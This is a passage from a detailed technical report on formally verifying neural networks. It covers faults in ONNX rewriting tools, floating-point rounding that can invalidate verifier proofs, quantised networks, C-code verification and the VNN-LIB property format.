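The formula is wrong at the edges when the input is padded with zeros. The original network adds the zeros after normalisation, but the merged layer adds them to the raw input and treats each one as if normalisation had turned it into t. The numbers from the previous example show the difference if the first step is changed to 2x + 1.

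| | Original network | Merged layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| After normalisation | [3, 3] | – |
| After padding | [0, 3, 3, 0] | [0, 1, 1, 0] |
| Kernel | [1, 1, 1] | [2, 2, 2] |
| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Output | [6, 6] | [7, 7] |

Every window in this example covers one padded position, which the merged layer counts as t = 1 and the original counts as 0. In a 224 by 224 image with a 3 by 3 kernel and one pixel of padding, only the 892 outputs along the border, 1.8% of the total, would be wrong.

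An error of this kind can produce a proof that is false for the original network. If both inputs range over [0, 1], each output of the original network lies between 2 and 6, and each output of the merged layer lies between 3 and 7. A verifier that reads the merged file can correctly prove that the merged layer's outputs never fall below 3, but the original network returns 2 when both inputs are 0.

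One repair is to pad with the value that normalisation would turn into zero, which is −t/s, or −0.5 here. The padded input becomes [−0.5, 1, 1, −0.5], and the merged layer returns 2 · 1.5 + 3 = 6. Each channel needs its own padding value, and none exists if s is 0 and t is not. The other repair is to use a separate bias at each position, which requires a fixed image size and an extra Add node.

SlimONNX makes neither repair. Its preset for cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks, turns off the merging of a normalisation with the convolution that follows it. Ma warns that this merging fails if the convolution has padding and the normalisation has a non-zero bias β. His condition is too narrow, because the error depends on t rather than β. With s = 2, β = 0 and μ = −0.5, the normalisation is again 2x + 1, so the merged layer is wrong even though β is zero.

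Ma's post is also inconsistent about the order of the layers and the safeguard. In his closing lessons he attributes the error to a convolution followed by normalisation, which the derivation above shows to be safe. He also writes there that SlimONNX detects padding and skips the step, but when discussing the cGAN preset he says that it disables the step without checking for padding. An engineer who turns the step on for another model should therefore compare the outputs near the image borders. AMD lists batch normalisation folding only into the preceding layer, which padding cannot affect.

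### Number types, shared outputs and ordering

Folding a normalisation into a convolution can be mathematically correct and still produce a faulty file if their constants use different number types, such as 32-bit and 64-bit floating point. Multiplying 32-bit weights by 64-bit constants gives 64-bit weights, which no longer match the 32-bit data. ONNX's *BatchNormalization*, the operator's official history, shows that all inputs had to share one type until version 14 allowed a different type for the mean and variance, and version 15 allowed another for the scale and bias. Ma spent days tracing differences of about 10⁻⁸ to mixed types, and SlimONNX now converts merged weights back to their original type.

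This conversion rounds the weights. The exact product of two 32-bit floating-point numbers can have 48 significant binary digits, but the 32-bit format keeps only 24. So the stored kernel is usually not exactly sW, and the merged network differs slightly from the original even if a verifier evaluates both in exact arithmetic.

Residual networks complicate folding because a later node may reuse the convolution's output. Suppose a convolution returns 3, a normalisation turns this into 2 · 3 + 1 = 7, and a later Add node adds the original 3 to give 10. Folding the normalisation into the convolution makes the convolution return 7, so the value 3 no longer exists. If the Add node still refers to the old value by name, the file is invalid and the engineer sees an error. If the rewriter redirects the Add node to the new value, the file loads, but the network returns 14 instead of 10.

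SlimONNX avoids this by merging two nodes only if exactly one node uses the first node's output. Ma's published check counts only nodes, so it would miss an intermediate value that is also an output of the whole network.

Node order affects reproducibility more than it affects the function the network computes. The version of the absolute-value network with one Neg, two Relu and one Add node has three valid orders, since one Relu can come before the Neg, between the Neg and the other Relu, or after both. An early version of SlimONNX produced different graphs from the same model, which Ma traced to the order in which the program went through the stored weights. SlimONNX now sorts the nodes into a fixed order and the weights by name, so an auditor can rerun it on the original file and check that the result is identical to the file the verifier read. A match establishes where the file came from,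 but it does not rule out a faulty merge, which would be reproduced in the same way.

### Pinned packages and a doubtful version change

SlimONNX requires exactly ONNX 1.17.0, ONNX Runtime 1.20.0 and NumPy 2.2.4. Ma attributes this to a problem he had while preparing for the 2024 competition. A model exported at opset 16 and rewritten with ONNX 1.16.0 gave outputs that differed by about 10⁻⁸, and the difference disappeared with ONNX 1.17.0. He concludes that batch normalisation handles ε differently in opsets 16 and 17.

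The operator's official history contradicts this. Batch normalisation has versions 1, 6, 7, 9, 14 and 15, so opsets 16 and 17 both use version 15. Versions 14 and 15 also have the same inference formula. The explanation appears to come from confusing package numbers with opset numbers, which ONNX's release table lists separately.

| Number | Package with this number | Package that introduced this opset |
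|---|---|---|
| 16 | ONNX 1.16, which has opset 21 | ONNX 1.11 |
| 17 | ONNX 1.17, which has opset 22 | ONNX 1.12 |

The difference Ma observed may still have been real. For outputs near 0.1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a difference of 10⁻⁸ is roughly a change in the last binary digit. A different order of operations or the mixing of number types could have caused it. Mixed number types produced errors of the same size during the same preparations.

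Ma also says that ONNX Runtime 1.20.0 matches the operator definitions of ONNX 1.17.0, but ONNX Runtime's compatibility table lists version 1.20 as implementing ONNX 1.16.1 and opset 21, one opset behind ONNX 1.17.0. SlimONNX is unaffected because it writes opset 20, which both packages support.

Fixing package versions helps prevent upgrades from changing results unexpectedly. The release notes of ONNX 1.21.0, for example, include a correction to integer division, which now rounds towards zero, so that −7 divided by 2 gives −3 instead of −4. ONNX's rules allow a release to clarify an ambiguous definition without a new operator version, so software that follows the definitions can behave differently after an ordinary upgrade. Renesas's instructions fix the versions of TensorFlow, ONNX and the exporter but not ONNX Simplifier, so the same commands may produce a different graph next year.

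Because SlimONNX pins its ONNX version, it falls behind new releases. It requires ONNX 1.17.0, which has no definitions beyond opset 22, while ONNX's *API Reference* already describes release 1.23.0, six releases later, with opset 28. NVIDIA's TensorRT 11 supports models up to opset 25. An engineer who exports a model at opset 25 for TensorRT cannot pass the same file to SlimONNX and would have to export the model again for the verifier.

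### Translating the graph into PyTorch code

Verifiers built on PyTorch need the model as a PyTorch program. An existing converter, onnx2pytorch, stores the list of ONNX nodes and, each time the model runs, looks up and executes the operators one by one. In *TorchONNX*, Ma objects that users can hardly read or edit such a model, and that it works poorly with vmap, a PyTorch function that runs a program on many inputs at once.

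TorchONNX writes ordinary PyTorch source code instead. It first converts the model to opset 20 and determines the shapes. Next it records which node feeds which, chooses a PyTorch equivalent for each node, and removes unused parts. Finally it generates the code and tidies it. A Gemm node, for example, computes

αAB + βC,

with optional transposition of A and B. If α and β are 1 and only B is transposed, this is PyTorch's standard linear layer, and the generated program contains one line that an engineer can recognise.

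Readable code makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them. Exported models often fix the batch size at 1, and TorchONNX lets it vary again. When a Reshape has the target (1, −1), the rule Ma prints replaces it with a command that keeps the first dimension and flattens the others. The result is the same for a single image, but a tensor of shape (2, 3) without a batch dimension would stay (2, 3) under this rule when it should become (1, 6).

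The vmap function causes a more serious problem because it requires results of a fixed size. In CCTSDB YOLO, a traffic-sign benchmark, the network cuts out part of a tensor at a position that depends on its input. If the position is outside the tensor, ordinary PyTorch code returns an empty result. The vmap version, which is the default, returns zeros and marks the result as invalid. Ma states in one place that the two versions agree for all inputs and in another that they may differ for positions outside the tensor. A proof that covers such positions would depend on which statement is right.

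### What the tests establish

Ma reports 100% success for SlimONNX on 23 benchmark suites from the 2024 competition, which contain over 100 models. The competition's own report lists 20 benchmarks, so he probably counts some versions separately. He counts a rewrite as successful if SlimONNX did not crash and ONNX Runtime could load and run the rewritten file. For models with test data, he also compared outputs before and after rewriting, and his sample code uses ten random inputs. The comparison allows an output of 1 to change by up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In the same post, he writes that a change of 10⁻¹⁰, about 110,000 times smaller, could invalidate a verification result.

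Ma reports 100% success for TorchONNX on 22 suites, one of which consists of four unit-test models. His table counts 15 networks for ACAS Xu, which originally had 45. The test program classifies a conversion as failed only if the largest absolute error is at least 0.01 and the largest relative error is at least 100%. It classifies conversions that neither pass nor fail as tolerance mismatches, and Ma does not say how many models fall into this category.

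These results are useful evidence that the programs run on the competition's models, but the developer did the testing himself, on the same benchmarks he had written the presets for.

*OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) independently tested ONNX Optimizer, on which ONNX Simplifier builds, and found many more problems. The study compared the outputs of 130 models from ONNX's public collection on standard datasets before and after optimisation. The optimiser crashed or produced an invalid model in 12 cases (9%), and the outputs differed in 34 (26%). Image classifiers were the most affected, at 30%, while text models were largely unaffected.

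Whenever the outputs differed, Louloudakis and Rajan applied each of the optimiser's 47 rewriting steps separately to find the cause. They identified 15 faults, 14 of them previously unknown, and linked them to nine of the steps and to the optimiser more generally. Some differences may not come from wrong rewrites, because the study compared classifiers by the ranking of their top labels, and rounding alone can swap two labels with nearly equal scores. The models also used opsets 7 to 12, which are older than those in most current exports. Even so, the study shows that a widely used optimiser can change real models without anyone noticing.

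Broader tests also give lower pass rates for translators. Burn, a machine-learning framework for the programming language Rust, turns ONNX files into Rust source code. For release 0.21.0, its developers used 1,615 of ONNX's own tests, which cover the operators systematically, and classified 717 (44%) as passed. They also check more than two dozen real models. TorchONNX supports just over 50 operators, while Burn's developers count 201 in ONNX, so success on the competition's models is little evidence of how well a translator handles models that use other operators.

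Whether random tests reveal an error depends on which inputs it affects. The padding error changes the outputs for every input, so a single test exposes it unless the change falls within the tolerance. Ten random tests would miss an error that affects only 1% of inputs about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). The out-of-range positions in CCTSDB YOLO could be such a case. Layer-by-layer comparison, which Eclipse Aidge's *Aidge ONNX API* offers for models imported into the Aidge framework, helps locate an error but still covers only the inputs tested.

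### Proving that a rewrite is correct

Engineers can avoid having to show that the rewritten graph matches the original by deploying the rewritten file. The proof then applies to the deployed model even if the rewriter made an error. This is not always possible, since the product may need a different opset or chip-specific operators. Rewriter errors matter mainly for proofs, because an engineer can check any counterexample by running it on the original model.

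Another approach is to prove the rewriting rules correct, which *TensorRight* (Arora, 2025) does automatically for rules used by tensor compilers. These rules are supposed to hold for tensors of any size and any rank (number of dimensions), but earlier systems could prove them only for particular ranks, such as rank 2 (matrices). TensorRight derives a limit on the rank and shows that a rule holds for all ranks if it holds in every case up to that limit. It then checks this finite number of cases.

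A rule can be proved this way only if its conditions are stated. The rule that merges a normalisation with the following convolution is false in general, and the numbers above are a counterexample. It is true if the convolution has no padding or t is zero. But a proven rule protects a model only if the rewriter's code applies exactly that rule and checks its conditions. SlimONNX's Python functions would need their own proof, or a program that generates them from proven rules. A proof in exact arithmetic would also not cover the rounding of the merged weights.

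A verifier could instead compare the two finished networks. If f is the original and g the rewritten one, the property is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every permitted x.

If the outputs of the original and rewritten networks are proven to differ by at most δ, then proving y ≤ 1.5 − δ for the rewritten network shows that the original satisfies y ≤ 1.5. Comparing the networks on ten random inputs does not establish such a δ, because their outputs could differ by more on other inputs.

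Equivalence can be hard to prove even for two identical networks. For two copies of the absolute-value network, plain interval arithmetic gives a range of [0, 2] for each output and therefore [−2, 2] for their difference, although the true difference is always zero. Even after the input range is split at 0, each piece of width w gives [−w, w] for the difference, so proving a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would take 200,000 pieces. A verifier that tracks the outputs as linear formulas in x needs only the split at 0, because the two formulas are then identical and cancel exactly. Such cancellations are less common in large networks, especially if the rewriter has changed their structure.

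The comparison also requires a verifier that can read both graphs. If the engineer rewrote the model because no verifier accepted the original, this method is unavailable, and the engineer has to base the argument on proven rules or on tests.

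## Proofs about real numbers and programs in floating point, 2021–2025

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, but the deployed program rounds almost every result. The network in the proof can therefore differ from the program that runs, even if the exporter and any rewriting program preserve the network exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the "implementation gap". Its causes include the number format, the order of operations, the choice of algorithm, conversion to integers and compilation.

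In 2021, two research groups showed how to exploit rounding to make verifiers produce false proofs. Later studies examined whether any verifier's proofs apply to the deployed program, and how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has manipulated.

### Precision and order

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and a 64-bit one has 53. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Just above 2²⁴, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Szász and colleagues illustrate the effect of precision with 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

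The order of operations matters too. In 64-bit arithmetic the gap reaches 2 at 2⁵³, which gives two results for the same sum:

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2

In the first line, the program rounds away each 1 separately. In the second, it adds the two 1s first, and their sum is large enough that it is not rounded away.

Rounding can also make a function decrease where its mathematical definition does not. SoftSign, which computes x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 it is 0.93749994. The exact denominator for the second input, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers and rounds up to 16.00000381, which is enough to lower the quotient. If a verifier bounds SoftSign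 by evaluating it at the two ends of a range, the bounds hold for the mathematical function, but the program's output can fall slightly outside them.

### Why an ONNX file does not fix the order

A Gemm or Conv node specifies which products to add but leaves the order to the runtime. Three numbers can be added in three different orders, and ten in more than 34 million, even if a + b and b + a count as the same. One unit in a layer with 784 inputs adds 784 products. The file records number types, and VNN-LIB 2.0 lets properties specify them too, but number types do not determine the order of addition.

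Parallel hardware splits a long sum into parts, computes them at the same time and then combines them. The split can depend on the processor, the library and the batch size, and on some systems the parts arrive in a different order on each run.

The runtime's choice of convolution algorithm affects which arithmetic operations are performed as well as their order. The Winograd algorithm, one of the faster methods, first transforms the data to reduce the number of multiplications. It gives the same result as a direct sum in exact arithmetic, but has larger rounding errors in floating point.

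When an optimiser fuses two layers, it rounds the fused weights once, in advance, and the program no longer rounds the intermediate values on every run. Many verifiers also fuse layers, so their calculations can differ from the program's even if the program fuses none.

### Images at the edge of a proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020; published in conference proceedings in 2021), Jia and Rinard tested whether these small differences can make a proof false. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the problem into linear constraints with some integer variables and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. Their two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), had ordinary weights from robustness training.

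For each network, the researchers took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded and would fail if the brightness were lowered by as little as another 10⁻⁷. The verifier also supplied the image in the permitted set that was closest to being misclassified, for which the correct label won by a tiny margin. The researchers then made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that image's pixels. At that scale the scores fluctuate because of rounding alone, and some changes pushed the correct label into second place.

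They repeated the search for five implementations of convolution in PyTorch. The table shows for how many of the 32 images they found a counterexample to the proof.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
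| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (26%), and Winograd accounted for 32 of them. A proof that holds for one implementation can therefore be false for another with the same weights. The success rate is of little use for estimating the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the brightness so that each proof barely held. A longer search might also find more successful attacks, since some attempts failed only because MIPVerify ran out of time.

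Verifiers with looser bounds were less vulnerable. CROWN, the incomplete method on which α,β-CROWN builds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds overestimate how much a perturbation can change the network's output, and the overestimate is larger than the rounding errors here. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN give a wrong proof by designing a network with a unit that CROWN proves is always inactive but that rounding activates in all five implementations.

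Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), built a network that provokes numerical errors in the verifier's solver. When Szász and colleagues later ran it on several tools, it caused wrong results in MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all rely on optimisation, but in none of the tools that rely on bound propagation with careful rounding. Solvers with exact arithmetic could in principle prevent such errors. However, Jia and Rinard point out that these solvers' results would apply only to a program that also computes exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that does.

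### Why careful bounds can still miss the program's output

A verifier can achieve theoretical soundness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its final interval contains the exact result. Practical soundness is harder because the interval must contain every possible output for an input, and one input can have several if the order of operations varies between runs.

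In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic does not guarantee bounds that contain a program's floating-point result. Suppose a verifier bounds the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ by adding the two ones first. Each step is exact, so it returns an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2. A program that starts with 2⁵³ returns 2⁵³, because each added 1 is lost to rounding. The interval excludes this result because the verifier's rounding accounts only for errors in its own calculation.

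The bounds hold if the verifier uses the program's precision and performs operations in the same order. The program's rounded value then lies between the verifier's rounded-down and rounded-up values at every step. If several orders are possible, the verifier must use one that gives the smallest output for its lower bound and one that gives the largest for its upper bound. Sorting the numbers does not reliably find these orders. For example, adding 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25 gives 2⁵³ + 6 in decreasing order and 2⁵³ + 4 in increasing order, so decreasing order does not give the minimum. It also fails to give the minimum for other numbers under a different rounding rule. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general.

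Verifiers that carry linear formulas through the network have the same weakness, because the formulas reduce to intervals for a sum of constants. DeepZ, part of the ERAN toolkit, adds an allowance for rounding at each step, but the allowance can be too small. When summing nine ones and 2⁵³, a verifier that adds the ones first gets about 2⁵³ + 8, and the allowance reduces its lower bound only to about 2⁵³ + 4. A program that adds the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time returns 2⁵³, which is below that bound.

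### Networks that react to their environment

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues modified an MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 98.11%. They added small units whose output is constant in exact arithmetic but varies with the precision and order of addition. These units control a hidden mechanism that changes the predicted labels, so the computing environment triggers it rather than the image. When the mechanism is triggered, the network's accuracy falls to 0.11%.

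The output of one kind of network depended on precision, and the output of three others, Order1 to Order3, depended on the order of addition. The researchers tried the order-based networks in eight environments, combining two machine-learning libraries (PyTorch and Flux), a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono and three versions of β-CROWN. A configuration passed if it proved robustness for none of 100 test images.

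| Network | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, depending on the version | 0 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

All the tools passed Order1 because ordinary interval bounds happen to cover its harmful output. The four that passed Order2 all belong to ERAN. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since these four use wider intervals and may also add terms in a different order.

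The precision test matters most for everyday use, because engineers may well run a verifier in 64-bit arithmetic and a product in 32-bit arithmetic. Order3 is a weaker practical threat, because none of the eight environments produced the output that the verifiers missed, though it is possible in principle. Order1 shows that the environment an engineer verifies and tests has to include the batch size. With PyTorch on a graphics card, it misclassified almost everything when images arrived one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten.

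These networks are dangerous mainly when a company accepts a model from an outside supplier who knows how the company will run it. They do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about a network the company trained itself.

### Counterexamples that worked on only one machine

The problem arose in the 2025 verification competition without anyone deliberately causing it. The organisers checked claimed violations by running the network on the tool's counterexample in ONNX Runtime. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not seen in earlier years.

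The organisers' second count therefore also accepts inputs that miss a violation by up to 10⁻⁶, while the strict count requires a violation on the organisers' machine. When a counterexample is accepted, other tools that claimed the property holds can be marked wrong and lose 150 points each before scaling. The table gives the regular-track scores and the number of answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

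| Tool | Score, strict | Score, with tolerance | Wrong, strict | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the only change in the ranking was a swap between fifth and sixth place. NNV lost 99.1 points and fell behind nnenum. The loss nearly equals the 100 points NNV had earned as the best tool on CIFAR100, the benchmark with the 19 disputed answers.

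The competition shows that hardware-dependent counterexamples occur on ordinary benchmarks, but the 433 extra wrong answers do not measure how often. SobolBox, which offers no proofs, gave 382 of them, and one counterexample can show that several tools' answers are wrong. Some inputs may also come within 10⁻⁶ of a violation on every machine without causing one.

Both rules have drawbacks. The strict rule makes the organisers' machine the standard for everyone, while the tolerant rule can mark a proof as wrong even though nobody has produced an actual violation. The organisers suggest research into counterexamples that work on all hardware. An engineer who knows the target device only needs to run the counterexample on that device.

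### How often ordinary networks are affected

A safety margin for rounding error, such as proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999, is valid only if someone proves a limit on the rounding error of the network in question. Jia and Rinard argue that nothing otherwise guarantees the margin is large enough, since a network can enlarge rounding errors by any factor.

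Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, derives such a limit for fully connected networks and also measures how much it matters. The starting point is a fast robustness check based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the lead of the winning label over another label can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is m and the input may move by a distance of at most ε, the label cannot change as long as

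m > Lε.

This check is deliberately cautious because L usually overstates the network's sensitivity. Murray tested three 32-bit image classifiers, using a formally verified program that computes the check without rounding, and found that this caution does not always cover rounding errors in the networks. For each network, he stopped after finding 30 pairs of inputs that refuted a certificate. The permitted distances in these cases were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to be of practical interest.

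A search around every certified test image found no false certificates at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3. Most images pass the check by a wide margin, and rounding errors in these networks are tiny.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a large constant to the values in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors, just as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The original check certified 9,549 images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the other two networks, it refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%).

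### A margin that accounts for rounding

Murray's own check adds two terms to the condition:

m > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E₂ limits it at any other permitted input. Both come from a standard result about sums of products. Apart from a tiny extra term for numbers near zero, the error in adding n products is at most

γₙ · (sum of their absolute values), with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

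where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit arithmetic. The limit holds for every order of addition. For nine ones and 2⁵³, it allows an error of about 10, so the lower bound is about 2⁵³ − 1 and covers the output that the earlier interval methods miss.

The certifier applies this limit layer by layer. The error after a layer is at most the incoming error multiplied by roughly the layer's greatest amplification, plus the new rounding error. The certifier also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format. An engineer can reduce the overestimate by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and using the measured values in place of some worst-case ones.

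The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each version of the check certifies.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
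| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

These figures also put an upper bound on how many of the original certificates rounding could make false. For MNIST, the measured version confirms all but 0.09 percentage points of them. For CIFAR-10, it cannot decide 13.17 points, but this does not suggest that those certificates are wrong. Murray attributes the difference mainly to the size of the CIFAR-10 inputs relative to the permitted change, because an EMNIST network of the same design lost little.

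The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes a few milliseconds per input. It covers only fully connected networks whose activation functions involve no rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh. It certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic because the error limits become too large. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof. Nobody had tampered with the six networks, but they were not otherwise ordinary, since all had been specially trained to keep L small.

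A complete verifier is less protected from floating-point error because it lacks the conservatism that helps the Lipschitz check. Jia and Rinard's darkened images show how it fails near the boundary, but their experiment does not show how often it fails on unmodified images.

### Fixed environments and tools that claim floating-point soundness

Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment. If a program always adds in the same order with the same precision and rounding rule, a verifier can follow those steps and obtain valid bounds. This suits a single-threaded program on a small controller. A company running the program on a graphics card would have to use fixed algorithms and a fixed batch size, and would probably lose some speed. It would also have to repeat the proof after any software update that changes the calculation.

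Developers of some verifiers claim that their tools account for floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT's developers state in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that the tool maintains "floating-point soundness" and always returns bounds that contain the true results. Their short description does not specify which orders of addition or which hardware this covers, and Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT. Similar claims are made for DeepPoly and DeepZ, yet both missed the Precision and Order3 networks. A company that relies on such a claim therefore needs to know whether the bounds contain the exact result or every result its device can produce.

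Researchers disagree about ERAN, the toolkit that contains DeepPoly and DeepZ. Murray describes it as the only other public verifier that is sound for floating-point execution at the size of his networks. He used its GPU version, which Szász and colleagues did not test. In its standard 32-bit mode, that version certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers because its allowance for rounding was so large.

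### Quantised networks

Many small devices run quantised networks, which store weights or intermediate values as low-precision integers. Quantisation changes the function by much more than ordinary floating-point rounding does. Suppose a layer computes y = 0.36x for x between 0 and 10, and the quantised version rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. The weight becomes 0.4, so y can reach 4 instead of 3.6. A verifier can correctly prove y ≤ 3.8 for the original network, but the deployed quantised network violates that bound.

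Verifying the quantised network directly requires rules for rounding, which turns a smooth line into a staircase, and for clipping, which moves values outside the integer range to the nearest end of that range. A bit-vector method represents each integer by its binary digits and each operation by a logic circuit. This reproduces rounding and clipping exactly, but the number of logical variables grows quickly with the size of the network.

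Integer sums also do not depend on the order of addition, as long as no total exceeds the available range. Jia and Rinard describe how to get the same property on floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the hardware's error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The verifier and the program then compute the same function, whatever algorithm the hardware uses. Szász and colleagues also see fixed-point arithmetic with a known limit on rounding as a possible route to practical soundness.

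Binarised networks restrict weights, activations or both to +1 and −1, so sums of a few million such values are exact in 32-bit arithmetic. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark contains three binarised networks with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 43 of its 45 instances in 2025. Two of the networks also contain up to 2,368 real-valued parameters for batch normalisation, which can reintroduce rounding. These two recognise 95% to 96% of German signs, while the one with only binary parameters recognises 82%. The three networks used different image sizes, so the lack of real-valued parameters may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy.

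### Verifying the generated code

A company can also translate the network into C and verify the resulting program. General software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC model the machine's number formats, including rounding and overflow. A C program also specifies the order of its operations, which an ONNX file does not.

Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs. They generated the network code with onnx2c and keras2c, two converters for microcontrollers. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and each contains a property already known to be true or false. For functions of one 32-bit number, the researchers checked the property by trying every possible input. Of 58 properties of basic functions, such as the exponential and the sine, 16 were false for the actual code.

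On average, the tools answered 11% of the cases correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably verify more than one layer at a time, and the single layers in the collection have only 2 to 10 inputs. In earlier work that Manino and colleagues cite, software verifiers failed to prove that two ways of multiplying matrices agree once the dimensions exceeded 10 × 10 × 10. The competition's verifiers have solved some instances on a network with 138 million parameters, but they model its arithmetic with real numbers rather than floating point.

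The mathematical library causes part of the difficulty. The C language does not fix the last digits of the results of functions such as the exponential, so different systems can return different values. Manino and colleagues gave the tools the source code of two well-specified libraries, but the results improved only slightly. A proof about C code also assumes that the compiler preserves the order and rounding of the operations, but some compiler settings change them.

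The tools have improved since the researchers released the first version of the collection in 2023. Most did much better in 2024, while the release of version 2.0 in late 2025 had a smaller effect. SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, has included the collection since its 2026 edition, which gives developers of general verifiers a regular reason to work on neural network code.

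## Giving models and properties a precise meaning, 2024–2026

Most verifiers read two files, an ONNX model and a VNN-LIB property. In 2024, neither format had a definition comparable to the C standard, which specifies what most C programs compute. The developers of VNN-LIB have since published one for VNN-LIB, and an industrial working group has begun to define ONNX operators for safety-critical use. Other researchers generate properties from a better-defined language or define the whole network inside a proof assistant.

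### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left open

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no official grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers implemented mutually incompatible variants of it. In practice, what counted as valid depended on the parser, so a file could load in one tool and fail in another. *vnnlib*, an early Python parser, was designed to accept everything that an example parser written for the competition accepted, and more. Even variable names differed between competition files, which use X_0, and Roy and colleagues' sample of a 1.0 query, which uses X0.

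Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input and one output, and it numbered the elements of each tensor in a single list. A reader had to know the order of that list to find a pixel. In a 28 by 28 image, counting from zero, the pixel in row 2 and column 3 is number 59 if the list runs row by row and number 86 if it runs column by column. The files were also long, and Cordeiro and colleagues give an example of a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

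Users could not specify in the language whether a property referred to exact or floating-point arithmetic. For example, if a network computes y = (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴, the requirement that y ≥ 1 when x = 1 holds in exact arithmetic but fails in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Two verifiers could therefore give opposite answers to the same query, and no one could tell from the file which arithmetic the user had meant.

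Finally, version 1.0 had no formal semantics, that is, no rule that turns every query into one definite mathematical problem. Without such a rule, nobody can prove that a verifier answers queries correctly, or that a program generating or rewriting queries preserves their meaning. The lack of a rule also leaves room for misreadings, such as Demarchi and colleagues' cruise-control example, whose output constraint described the desired behaviour instead of the violation.

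### Why ONNX makes the problem harder

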